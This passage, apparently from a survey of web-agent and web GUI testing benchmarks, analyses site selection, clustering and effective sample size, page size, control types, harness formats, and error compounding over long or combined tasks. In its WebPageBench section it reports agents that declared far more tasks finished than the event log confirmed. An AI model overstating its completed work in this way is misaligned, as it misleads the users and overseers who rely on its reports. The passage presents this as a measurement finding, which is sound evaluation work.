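Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Web GUI Testing*, compared their tool, WebRLED, with four others on six applications from earlier studies and six more complex ones. WebRLED had the highest code coverage on both sets, but second place went to WebExplor on the reused applications and to FragGen on the complex ones. The applications may not be the only cause of this change, because coverage was measured on browser code for the first set and on server code for the second. Errors were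 defined the same way for both sets, and WebExplor ranked second by errors found on the reused applications, with an average of 3.1, and fourth on the complex ones, with 1.8. These gaps are about one error per application, so they are suggestive at best.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing*, a different group from the one behind MiniWoB++, ran five tools on the same six reused applications. They publish the coverage for each application, so it is easy to recalculate the averages with one left out. Removing Petclinic, a demonstration site for a veterinary clinic, has a striking effect:

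| Tool | Average coverage, six applications | Average coverage without Petclinic |
|---|---|---|
| WebRLED | 57.6% (1st) | 52.1% (1st) |
| WebExplor | 52.5% (2nd) | 45.9% (4th) |
| FragGen | 50.4% (3rd) | 48.3% (3rd) |
| GPTWeb | 49.4% (4th) | 48.5% (2nd) |
| Crawljax | 49.1% (5th) | 45.7% (5th) |

GPTWeb is the only one of the five tools in which a language model chooses every action. It ranks second or fourth depending on one of the six applications. WebRLED's first place is more secure, because it leads by several points in both columns. Anyone with results for each site can repeat this calculation in a few minutes, and it is more informative than a general warning about the choice of sites.

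Most papers warn in general terms that their selection may be biased or that their results may not generalise, usually in a section on threats to validity. Gu and colleagues write that "The selection of web applications could be biased" and respond that nine of their 12 applications come from earlier research. Liu, Yang and colleagues raise the same threat and respond that many earlier studies have used their applications. *Evaluating More with Less* covers ten public benchmarks, from software engineering to web navigation, but still cautions that its results "may not generalize to other domains, languages, or benchmarks".

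Reusing applications does stop researchers from searching for sites on which their own tool performs well, and it gives readers other results to compare. Gu and colleagues reused applications but also added more complex ones and ran their tool on 50 popular websites.

But if the six applications were unrepresentative when they were collected in 2019, using them in more papers would not make them representative. Agreement between those papers is also weak evidence, because they use the same sites. Developers may have tuned their tools to these applications over the years. Bean and colleagues add that reused tasks are more likely to have appeared in a language model's training data.

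Scores from different studies may not be comparable even when the studies reuse the same websites. On Pagekit, a publishing system among the six, WebRLED covered 39.8% of the code in the study by Gu and colleagues and 24.0% in the one by Liu, Yang and colleagues. Gu's team gave each tool an hour, Liu and Yang's team gave each tool half an hour, and the set-ups also differed in other ways.

Liu, Yang and colleagues argue that their six applications are diverse enough to reveal meaningful differences between the tools, which is a better defence of their choice than reuse. Their results support this, as no tool performs best on every application. But a set of sites can reveal such differences and still poorly represent the sites where people want to use the tools.

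### How many websites a benchmark covers

*Back to Basics* (2026), which introduces a synthetic benchmark of 65 multi-page sites, describes the usual trade-off between coverage and control in web-agent benchmarks: those that researchers host themselves are realistic but cover few sites, while live ones cover more sites but are less stable. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes the coverage of live benchmarks as limited too, in the number and variety of sites and in the range of things users want to do.

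The selection continues when people write the tasks. For *AutoWebGLM*, 20 annotators spent a month recording how they carried out tasks on assigned websites. They skipped tasks that were unclear or unachievable, and could rewrite or abandon any that turned out not to be doable. This is good practice for producing clean data, but it leaves only tasks that an annotator could complete in one sitting. Live benchmarks also lose tasks as sites change, which favours sites that change slowly.

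Shahbandeh and colleagues evaluated their agent on the Mind2Web-Live test set, which has 104 tasks in three domains: 31 in entertainment, 38 in shopping and 35 in travel. It has no separate domain for banking, healthcare or office software. The mix of tasks within each domain also affects the result. The agent completed 48.4% of the entertainment tasks overall, but it completed eight of the nine about films (88.9%) and about 32% of the other 22.

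### Clustering by website

Tasks on the same website share a layout, login procedure and defences against bots, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Shahbandeh and colleagues' agent could not complete any task on the travel site Viator because it met a Captcha, so a second task on that site added almost no information.

The agent's success rates of 0% on some sites and 100% on others are weaker evidence of clustering than they look, because a site with a single task can only score 0% or 100%. Operator's success rates in the test by Akkil and colleagues, which ranged from 35% to 100% across sites, are stronger evidence, because sites had about 36 tasks on average and chance alone would rarely produce such a wide range.

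Survey statisticians have a standard way to account for such clusters. Suppose a benchmark has *k* websites with *m* tasks each, and the outcome of any one task has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks on the same site. If ρ is 0, the site makes no difference, and if it is 1, all tasks on a site succeed or fail together. The variance of the average over one site's tasks is

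(σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

because each of the *m* outcomes is correlated with the *m* − 1 others. Averaging over *k* independent sites divides this by *k*. The result is the variance for *km* independent tasks, σ² / *km*, multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would produce an equally precise estimate.

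If ρ is 0.1, a benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 websites has about 2.2 tasks per site and a design effect of 1.12. A benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 applications has 15 tasks per application and a design effect of 2.4. The table adds three existing test sets for comparison. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) gives the count for WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of common web applications, and *WebForge* (2026) gives the count for Mind2Web.

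| Test set | Tasks | Sites | Effective sample | Standard error at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with many sites | 300 | 136 | 268 | 3.1 points |
| Example with few sites | 300 | 20 | 125 | 4.5 points |
| WebArena | 812 | 6 | 56 | 6.7 points |
| Akkil and colleagues' Operator test | 535 | 15 | 120 | 4.6 points |
| Mind2Web | 2,350 | 137 | 899 | 1.7 points |

If all 812 WebArena tasks were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 points, about a quarter of the figure in the table. *WebForge* counts four applications in WebArena instead of six, which would reduce the effective sample further, to 38.

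Adding tasks to the same sites soon stops improving precision. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches *k* / ρ, which is 200 for 20 sites when ρ is 0.1. A benchmark with a million tasks on 20 applications would therefore be less precise than the one with 300 tasks on 136 websites.

The comparison depends on the assumption that ρ is 0.1. If ρ is 0.3, the standard errors of the two example benchmarks rise to 3.4 and 6.6 points. An evaluator can estimate ρ from the results if each site has several tasks, but six sites are too few for a reliable estimate. The formula also assumes that every site has the same number of tasks, and an uneven spread usually increases the standard error.

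This correction is necessary only when the claim extends to sites outside the benchmark. If the claim is only about those six WebArena applications, the test already includes all of them, so variation between sites adds no sampling error. The correction can also be smaller when two agents are compared on the same tasks. A site where both agents fail lowers both scores, so the difference between the scores varies less from site to site than the scores do. The design effect describes only the precision of the estimate, so it cannot correct for a benchmark whose sites are all shops and travel agencies, however many sites it has.

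The same reasoning applies within MiniWoB++, with tasks in place of websites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* lists the suite as 625 tasks, which probably means five random variations of each of 125 pages. Shaw and colleagues evaluated Pix2Act three times, each time on a fresh set of 100 random variations of each of their 59 tasks. The average scores were 96.2%, 96.4% and 96.1%. Their standard deviation, 0.15 points, measures how much the score depends on the random names and numbers in the instructions. If one treats the 59 tasks as a random sample of such tasks, the spread of their individual scores implies a standard error of about one point, more than six times as large. Error bars based on episodes alone therefore make the result look much more certain than it is. Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates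 or statistical tests to compare results.

### Mind2Web and its held-out websites

Having many websites makes it possible to test directly whether an agent copes with new ones. Mind2Web, which Deng and colleagues published in 2023, contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, with a human demonstration of each. Its test data come in three parts:

- **Cross-task:** new tasks on websites that also appear in the training data.
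- **Cross-website:** tasks on websites that the training data lack, though they include similar sites.
- **Cross-domain:** tasks from whole areas of the web that the training data lack.

An agent trained on some shops might be tested on a new purchase at one of them (the cross-task part), then on a shop it has never seen, then on a new kind of site. If its score falls sharply between the familiar shop and the new one, it has probably learned the layouts of particular sites. Testing on new random variations of MiniWoB++ tasks is closest to the cross-task part, but easier in one respect because the agent already knows the type of task.

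A score can also fall because the new websites are harder. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, one has to test the same tasks with and without training on them, and Shaw and colleagues did this on a small scale. They held nine MiniWoB++ tasks out of Pix2Act's training, which used only demonstrations, and the agent averaged 28.3% on them. When the training included those tasks, it averaged 65.5%. The tasks were equally difficult in both conditions, so the 37-point drop is due to unfamiliarity. The drop may be larger for new tasks in general, because the team hand-picked nine that they thought an agent could reasonably work out from the other 50.

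The distinction between the three parts matters much less for a general-purpose language model that has not been trained on Mind2Web. None of the websites appeared in its task-specific training, but some may have appeared in its pretraining text. A similar score on all three parts could therefore mean that the model generalises well, or that its pretraining text covered many of the sites.

The original benchmark also has a limit that remains however the data is divided. *WebForge* points out that the benchmark uses saved copies of pages and checks whether the agent predicts the next recorded action. The agent never has to recover after its own mistake takes it to a page that the demonstrator did not visit. The cross-website part therefore measures whether an agent can pick the right next step on an unfamiliar site, which is necessary for completing a task there but not sufficient.

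Readers also need to check which part of Mind2Web a paper used. *LifeMem*, the study of how agents reuse experience, uses only the cross-task set. This suits its question, but that set is the part of the benchmark that least tests agents on new websites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* labels its test sets in a similar way to Mind2Web's three parts. Its agent trained in the WebArena environment, so WebArena counts as familiar, while MiniWoB and two sets of ServiceNow tasks count as different environments. The labels show which scores can support a claim about new sites, although these three environments cover only one business platform and one collection of toy pages.

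## Comparing page size and interface controls

A benchmark can include the right type of task but set it on a much easier page. When an agent books a flight, an airline's site gives it far more to read than a toy page does, and different controls to operate. Both differences affect whether an agent succeeds at a given type of task as often on real sites as in the benchmark. An evaluator can measure them before running any agent.

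### How much the agent has to read

In an early comparison, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the search form from the Alaska Airlines mobile site inside the MiniWoB software. The form has over 200 DOM elements, compared with roughly 10 to 50 in a MiniWoB task, and its screen is seven times as large. A typical episode takes at least 11 actions. Their agent still earned an average reward of 0.97 after a single demonstration. On a harder version, with a passenger counter and a seat menu inside a collapsed panel, it earned 0.86 after ten demonstrations. But these rewards include partial credit, a short script replaced the airline's server, and the agent was trained and tested on the same form.

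For language models, tokens are a more useful unit of page size than elements. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a common interface for running web agents on many benchmarks, warns that an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens and a page's HTML can exceed 1,000,000. Averages are lower. *From User Interface to Agent Interface* (Ran, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports 51,648 tokens per page on Mind2Web, or 99% of the model's input at each step. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for WorkArena L1, a set of office tasks in the ServiceNow business software.

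| Pages | What was counted | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB tasks | DOM elements | about 10 to 50 |
| Alaska Airlines form | DOM elements | over 200 |
| WorkArena L1, average input per step | tokens, with accessibility tree | 6,720 |
| WorkArena L1, average input per step | tokens, with HTML | 56,653 |
| Mind2Web, average page | tokens | 51,648 |
| Very large pages | tokens, accessibility tree | over 100,000 |
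| Very large pages | tokens, HTML | over 1,000,000 |

Much of this text describes details a person wouldn't notice. Ran and colleagues show an Android search screen where 8 to 12 nodes represent a single search box, including separate nodes for the layout, placeholder text and icon.

A single count can also mislead, because a page with fewer elements can have more controls. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilds an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, five of them modelled on successive periods of the web. The average news page has 220 DOM elements in the oldest design and 128 in the 2024 design, but the number of links, buttons and other interactive elements rises from 33 to 63. Elements, interactive elements and tokens are therefore worth recording separately, on the test pages and on a sample of the real ones.

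### How shortening a page hides the element the agent needs

Most harnesses shorten long pages before the model reads them. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) lists the usual methods. A program may score each element against the instruction and keep the best matches, fixed rules may remove elements such as scripts, or a language model may choose which lines to keep. Many harnesses send the accessibility tree instead of the HTML. On a production page, any of these methods can remove an element the task requires, and the model will then fail even if it reasons well.

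The crudest method is to cut the page off at a fixed length. BrowserGym's companion tools remove text from the bottom by default. In TimeWarp's oldest encyclopedia design, the search box is at the bottom, and the average page has an accessibility tree of 21,837 tokens. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues say that researchers often face an 8,000-token limit when fine-tuning open models. With that limit and that default, the agent would never see the search box on such a page.

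*WebArena* (2023) offers a gentler option that shows the agent only the part of the page currently on screen. The agent can scroll to the rest, but it has to realise that something useful might be there.

Filtering elements by type creates a different problem, because developers often build buttons out of generic containers that a list of standard tags would miss. The agent in *WebWISE* (2023), for example, receives an element only if its tag or class is on a preset list.

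Accessibility trees lose details too. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints the same shop-administration page as a rich tree and as a simple one. Both trees include the "All Store Views" button, but only the rich one marks it as opening a menu and includes a link that has no name. *Region4Web* (2026) reports that BrowserGym removes wrapper elements that have no properties of their own, which collapses grouped items into one flat list. On a page with ten products, each with an "Add to cart" button, the agent may then have to match buttons to products by list order alone. *Region4Web* keeps the wrappers that group visible content and labels unnamed links with their web addresses.

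Small filtering errors compound over a task. If a filter keeps the needed element 98% of the time, independently at each step, it keeps every needed element across the 11 actions of the airline form in only about 80% of attempts (0.98¹¹). An otherwise perfect agent would therefore fail about one attempt in five, unless it could recover by asking for more of the page.

Shortening the page text does not always hurt performance. Ran and colleagues merged redundant nodes instead of deleting whatever looked irrelevant, which cut the text by 48.7% to 55.8% on average and left performance the same or better. An evaluator can check whether shortening did harm by saving the text the model received at each step and searching it for the element that the next correct action needed. If the element is missing, the harness caused the failure.

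### Controls that toy pages simplify or lack

An element can also be missing because the page has not created it yet. *WebWISE* distinguishes tasks whose target is on the page at the start from tasks where the agent must first click something to reveal it. Many controls on production websites require this first click. *ComponentBench* (2026) lists 97 types of controls in 14 families. MiniWoB++ has simple versions of the first few controls listed below, but toy pages usually lack the others.

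A date picker shows the agent a text field and, after a click, a grid of days for one month. The agent has to move to the right month before choosing a day, and it may click a day that belongs to the month before or after. *UI-CUBE* (2025) includes 20 date-picker designs, which differ in whether the user types or clicks, picks one date or a range, and has to work around blocked dates. In *FineState-Bench* (2026), models found controls more often than they set them to the exact value requested, and they almost never set dates, times or drop-down lists correctly. However, that test scores the state after one click, which puts controls that need several clicks at a disadvantage.

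When an agent types a city into an autocomplete field, the name appears in the box, but many sites register a choice only when the user clicks a suggestion. Suggestions also take a moment to load, so an observation taken too early does not include them. Shaw and colleagues avoided such delays by testing Pix2Act on versions of the autocomplete and date tasks without animation.

In a nested menu, the agent first sees only the top level, and the submenus may enter the DOM only after it clicks or hovers over an item. An agent that relies on its target being visible from the start treats it as missing or opens the wrong branch. Some of these menus can't be opened if the harness has no hover action.

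Browsers report the role and state of standard buttons, lists and sliders automatically, but for a custom widget built from generic containers they can report only what the developer added. In *WebSuite*, Li and Waldo (2024) describe an icon button that one agent could not use until they gave it an ARIA label, which is text that names a control for screen readers.

An **embedded frame** is a separate page inside the main page, and sites often use one for card payments. A harness that reads only the outer page's DOM shows the agent an empty box where a person sees a form. Even if the agent sees the fields in a screenshot, an action that looks up elements in the outer page will not find them.

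A file upload control appears as a button or an area for dropping files. Clicking it opens the operating system's file window, which is not part of the page, so the agent's next observation looks unchanged. The agent needs a special upload action and a file to upload.

An overlay, such as a dialog, banner or open menu, can cover a button that is still in the DOM. The agent reads the button's name and tries to click it, but the overlay intercepts the click. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show an example in which a list of suggestions covers Google's search button. BrowserGym passes the browser's error message to the model so the model can try to correct itself. Humphreys and colleagues point out that some early MiniWoB++ agents never faced this problem because their actions could operate a DOM element even when it was not visible.

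Li and Waldo measured agents' success on single controls, with little else on the page. They ran natbot, which reads text, and SeeAct, which also uses screenshots, eight times on each task.

| Control | natbot | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 100% | 100% |
| Link | 100% | 37.5% |
| Selection list | 100% | 0% |
| Nested menu | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Switch | 50% | 37.5% |
| Slider | 0% | 0% |
| Tooltip | 0% | 0% |
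| Filter on a data table | 0% | 0% |

Both agents are old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the causes of their failures remain more relevant. Li and Waldo attribute the slider failures to missing mouse actions, which a better model would not add. On the data table, natbot could operate the filter but searched for customers named "USA" instead of orders from the USA, a mistake a better model might well avoid. Li and Waldo found no switches, tooltips or data tables in MiniWoB or MiniWoB++.

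### Changing the interface while keeping the task

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the interface by giving the agent the same goal on several versions of a page. *Affora* (2026) does this for sixty components, each built in native HTML and with eight common component libraries. Correcting the components' semantics (the roles and names in the markup) raised success from 43% to 67%, and also exposing the available choices and the current state raised it to 90%. Changing colours and layout had little effect as long as the markup stayed intact. This may not hold for agents that work from raw pixels, since the screenshot reader in the study also received a numbered list of targets. Sliders remained difficult, with 3 successes in 27 attempts across the nine implementations.

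TimeWarp applies the idea to whole websites. It has 231 goals, such as finding a fact in an article or ordering a product under a certain price. Each goal can run on all six designs. The content stays the same while the layout, code and some of the workflow change. On the 2024 news design, for instance, the agent must click a magnifying-glass icon before a search box appears.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every design. Ishmam and Marino take this as a sign that the designs are equally difficult, but the results for the six designs are not fully independent. Participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen design, then repeated only the tasks they had failed and some harder ones on all six.

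The agents' results varied more, especially when they worked from images. The open model Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 19.4% and 27.5% across designs when it read the accessibility tree, and between 2.6% and 21.4% when it used screenshots with numbered marks on the elements. With plain screenshots, its scores varied by only one point because it completed hardly any tasks.

Chance could explain much of the smaller spreads. Each design's score comes from 103 test goals, attempted three times. At a success rate of 20%, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about six points between the best and worst of six equally hard designs. The eight-point spread for text is not far above that, while the 19-point spread for marked screenshots is well above it. Ishmam and Marino also report a flip rate, which counts goals that an agent solves on one design and fails on another. It was 75.3% for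 the smaller Qwen-3 4B, but without a comparison between repeated runs on the same design, nobody can tell how many of those flips the design caused.

Familiarity with a design also affects performance. After fine-tuning on the oldest design alone, Qwen-3 4B completed 23.0% of the tasks on it and 9.7% on the newest full design. Fine-tuning on five designs raised its score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%.

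TimeWarp covers only part of the gap between toy pages and production websites. Its shop pages average at most about 3,100 tokens, and its agents have no actions for hovering, dragging or uploading files, so it cannot test controls that require those actions.

### WebPageBench and its event log

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) mostly changes one interface setting at a time, whereas a whole redesign changes many things at once. The benchmark has six mock websites in Russian, including a hotel search, a rail-ticket shop and a grocery service. Its 152 tasks consist of 65 originals and 87 variants of 25 of those originals. Of the variants, 82 differ from their original in a single setting, which in 12 cases is the colour theme. One rail task, for example, asks for a ticket on 4 October 2026. The original has a pop-up calendar, and a variant has the browser's own date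 field, into which the agent must type the date in the right numeric format.

For any control, the sensitivity gap is

Δ = success on the original tasks − success on their variants

with only those originals counted that have a variant for the control. A large gap in either direction means that the agent's success depends on how the control is built. It does not reveal the reason, since a new control also changes the number of actions and the position of everything on the screen.

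Emelyanov and colleagues have so far published only overall scores, which mix originals and variants, so no one can calculate Δ from them. WebPageBench has a good design to copy, but its published results don't show how much a date picker or a menu matters.

Each mock site logs an event, with its details, whenever the application registers something, such as a chosen city or an item added to the basket. The event is the same whichever version of the control the agent used. Each task lists the events it requires, and the agent succeeds only if the log contains them all. Buying a rail ticket has seven conditions, so an agent that gets everything right except the fare class meets six of them and scores zero. This check catches mistakes that a confirmation page might not show. However, it does not cover the order of events, and an agent that makes an unwanted extra purchase could still pass unless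 one of the conditions rules it out.

The benchmark separately records whether the agent declared the task finished. Of 24 combinations of model and harness, 18 declared more successes than the log confirmed, five declared fewer, and one declared the same number. The largest gap was for GPT-5.6-luna in the OpenManus harness, where it declared every task finished but completed only 59%. In the OpenHands harness, the same model declared 63.8% of tasks finished, and 62.5% were confirmed. A test that relies on the agent's own declaration would therefore partly measure the harness. Gemini-3.8-flash under-reported its successes in OpenHands, making no declaration in 18 of 87 confirmed successes. Each combination ran only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but a 41-point gap is too large to be chance.

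### HTML or accessibility tree

The format in which a harness presents a page is also part of the interface. Enomoto and colleagues compared HTML with the accessibility tree on the 330 tasks of WorkArena L1, using 15 combinations of model and setting. For some models, they also varied how much reasoning text the model could generate before acting.

| Model and setting | Accessibility tree | HTML | Change in points |
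|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, budget of 16,384 tokens | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, budget of 128 tokens | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
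| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.8 |

The stronger models did better with HTML than with the tree, although the HTML was more than eight times as long. Most of the weaker models did worse with HTML. More thinking increased the advantage of HTML for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. It increased the disadvantage for gpt-oss-20b, because extra thinking helped that model much more with the tree than with HTML.

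The choice of format can change the result of a comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the large budget and gpt-oss-120b are about level when both read the accessibility tree, but Gemini leads by 18 points when both read HTML. MiniWoB++ would probably not show this difference because its pages are so short in either format.

Errors in individual actions may explain why the models diverge. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b much more often tried to use elements that did not exist. The stronger models had fewer clicks intercepted by overlapping elements. The HTML in this study included style information about which element lies on top. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used this information, but they did not test this by removing it.

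Two details limit how far the result generalises. Filtering and sorting lists account for 15.5 points of GPT-5.1's 17.5-point gain, so HTML might help much less on a site where people mainly fill in forms. When the researchers presented both versions of the page as indented text, Gemini's gain shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7, so some of its advantage came from the tags rather than the additional information.

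### Whether stronger models have closed the gap

Stronger models have made page length less of an obstacle. In 2023 Kim and colleagues shortened inboxes so that their model could read them, whereas GPT-5.1 does better with 57,000 tokens of HTML than with a summary. Changes in design may also matter less. To collect training examples for TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino had GPT-5 attempt 768 tasks across all six designs, and it completed 757. But GPT-5 was following plans that people had corrected and that drew on the known answers, so the result shows that it could operate every design, not how well it would have done without such plans.

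The harness still makes a large difference to newer models. GPT-5.6-luna completed between 59% and 80% of the WebPageBench tasks, depending on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B completed at least 74% in harnesses that gave it the page's elements, but 48% from screenshots alone. WebPageBench uses small mock sites, without the bulk of a production page. Neither study, nor the one on page formats, includes the most capable models available at the end of 2026, which may well cope better with awkward controls.

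No model can click a button that the harness has filtered out, or upload a file without an upload action. Evaluators can test for these limits by having a person attempt a few of the failed tasks with only the agent's observations and actions. If the person gets stuck at the same point, a stronger model probably will too.

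## Comparing task length, combined instructions and website failures

Real tasks can also be harder because they take more steps, combine several jobs in one instruction, or involve a page that fails to load. Researchers have measured each of these, in several cases by changing only one part of the test.

### How errors add up over a longer task

Furuta and colleagues count an average of 3.6 steps per task in MiniWoB and 7.7 in Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks that people carried out on real websites. A tenth of the Mind2Web tasks take 14 steps or more, and the longest takes 37.

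Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, has to get every step right, and is no more likely to go wrong after a mistake than before one. Its success rate on a task of *n* steps is then

*S* = *p*ⁿ

| Reliability per step | 3.6 steps (MiniWoB average) | 7.7 steps (Mind2Web average) | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| 98% | 93% | 86% | 55% |
| 95% | 83% | 67% | 21% |

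The agents in the first two rows are 3 points apart on MiniWoB-length tasks and 19 points apart on 30-step tasks. Short tasks can therefore make two agents look nearly equal when one is much better at long tasks.

Tests of this formula, mostly on tasks outside the browser, show that it can underestimate or overestimate success. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives agents long chains of calls to software interfaces. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single segments, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20 segments, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the checker mainly tests the last segment, so some earlier mistakes are not penalised. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3 30B did worse than the formula predicts. It completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, compared with a predicted 33.0%.

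The formula fails partly because mistakes cluster. In the computer-use runs analysed in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout a long run, about 11% of all steps would be wrong. At that overall rate, 30% of ten-step stretches would be free of mistakes if errors were independent, compared with 54% when they cluster this way. Clustering therefore makes flawless runs more common than the formula predicts from the average error rate, but it also makes an agent less likely to recover after a mistake.

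Clustering cannot explain results below the prediction, such as Qwen3 30B's. Those require agents to become less reliable as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Long tasks can also go wrong at the start. In *Beyond pass@1*, the model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. It is also a reasonable first estimate for a web agent, but not a measured result.

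Recent models can keep working for much longer than the 98% row suggests. At that reliability, an agent that never recovered from a mistake would complete 13% of 100-step tasks. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of 200 tasks within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. About a third of the tasks therefore succeeded only after step 100, and with a 100-step limit the harness would have recorded them as failures although the agent was still making progress.

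### CompWoB: several MiniWoB tasks in one

In 2023 Furuta and colleagues tested how agents handle several MiniWoB tasks at once. Their benchmark, CompWoB, has 50 tasks, each combining two to eight MiniWoB tasks. In one, the agent has to tick certain checkboxes, enter a password and then close a dialog.

The benchmark combines MiniWoB tasks and links their instructions with "and then". It draws on 65 tasks sorted by the average success rate of earlier agents, mostly using those above 80%. In five of the 50 combined tasks, the agent moves to a new page partway through, for example from a login form to an inbox. An episode succeeds only if the agent completes every part.

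The evaluation was zero-shot in the sense that agents could learn from examples of the single tasks but saw no examples of the combined ones. Furuta and colleagues chose this rule because nobody can prepare examples for every request users might make of a deployed agent.

The researchers tested three prompted agents (RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse) and three fine-tuned ones (WebGUM, HTML-T5 and HTML-T5++). HTML-T5++ is their own version of HTML-T5, trained on a rebalanced set of demonstrations, which raised its MiniWoB score from 85.6% to 95.2%.

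| Agent | MiniWoB | CompWoB | CompWoB, instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCI (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| AdaPlanner (GPT-3.5) | 92.9% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Synapse (GPT-3.5) | 98.5% | 25.4% | about 16% |
| **Average of these three** | **94.0%** | **24.9%** | **18.0%** |
| RCI (GPT-4) | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| HTML-T5++ | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |
| **Average of the three fine-tuned agents** | **85.4%** | **54.8%** | **31.0%** |

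The prompted agents led by almost nine points on MiniWoB but trailed by 30 on CompWoB. Synapse had the highest MiniWoB score but did worse than RCI on the combined tasks. So the agents' ranking on MiniWoB did not hold even on tasks made by combining MiniWoB tasks.

The last column comes from a second version of each task, in which the instruction names the later part first, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". The agent still has to do the same things in the same order. The fine-tuned agents lost 24 points and the prompted ones lost seven. The fine-tuned agents may have lost more because the training instructions always gave the steps in order.

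### Why the scores fell so far

Task length explains little of the prompted agents' drop from 94% success on MiniWoB to 24.9% on CompWoB. CompWoB tasks average 7.2 steps, twice the MiniWoB figure, and compounding errors alone would reduce a 94% success rate to about 88% (0.94²). Calculating the rate from the number of parts in each task gives an average of about 85%, because a few tasks have many parts.

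The results for RCI with GPT-4, the best of the prompted agents, also suggest that the number of parts was not the main problem.

| Kind of CompWoB task | Tasks | RCI with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy parts | 20 | 71.5% |
| Three easy parts | 10 | 57.0% |
| Four to eight easy parts | 5 | 58.4% |
| Two parts, including medium ones | 10 | 45.0% |
| Change of page partway through | 5 | 11.6% |

The agent did as well on tasks with four to eight parts as on tasks with three, and it completed 62% of the episodes of the eight-part task. It did worst on tasks with a change of page. HTML-T5++ completed 69.8% of those, so they are not especially hard in themselves. RCI drafts its plan from the first page, so it probably planned badly for a page it had not seen.

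Harder base tasks account for part of the drop in scores. RCI scored 26 points lower on combinations that included medium tasks than on combinations of two easy tasks. But most of CompWoB uses only easy tasks, while the MiniWoB average includes medium and hard ones, so from base-task difficulty alone one would expect scores to be higher on CompWoB than on MiniWoB.

The prompts probably matter more, because their designers wrote them for single tasks. Synapse received worked examples for only one part of each combined task. RCI received examples for at most two parts, even in the eight-part task, while the fine-tuned agents had trained on many of the single tasks. RCI also has settings for how often the model criticises and revises its plan, and the best values vary by task. When Furuta and colleagues ran it on *click-option*, a single MiniWoB task that recurs throughout CompWoB, it succeeded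 56% of the time at the recommended settings and 87% at the best ones. Some of the drop therefore appeared when RCI used fixed settings, even before tasks were combined.

Long instructions also contribute to failures. The average instruction has 37.3 tokens in CompWoB, 8.5 in MiniWoB and 19.2 in Mind2Web. Across the CompWoB tasks, success fell as instructions grew longer (a correlation of −0.58) and as the HTML became more deeply nested (−0.43). These correlations are hard to interpret because tasks with more parts also have longer instructions. The reversed instructions are better evidence because they change only the wording. Agents using GPT-3.5 often skipped a step in the middle of an instruction. Agents using GPT-4 did so less often but still made small mistakes, such as looking for a button labelled "Submit" when the label was "submit".

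CompWoB is good evidence that a prompt tuned on MiniWoB can fail when the request changes. It is weaker evidence that language models cannot combine simple tasks, because using GPT-4 doubled RCI's score without changing the method. The size of the performance drop may not carry over to real websites, since CompWoB instructions are about twice as long as those in Mind2Web.

### Combined tasks with newer models

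Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*. Their CompWoB+ combines ten MiniWoB tasks into pages with three to eight parts and has 100 test episodes for each size. The agent sees the page once and writes out all its actions.

| Model | Three parts | Eight parts | Eight parts, predicted by compounding | Eight parts, with the page split up |
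|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 92% | 88% |

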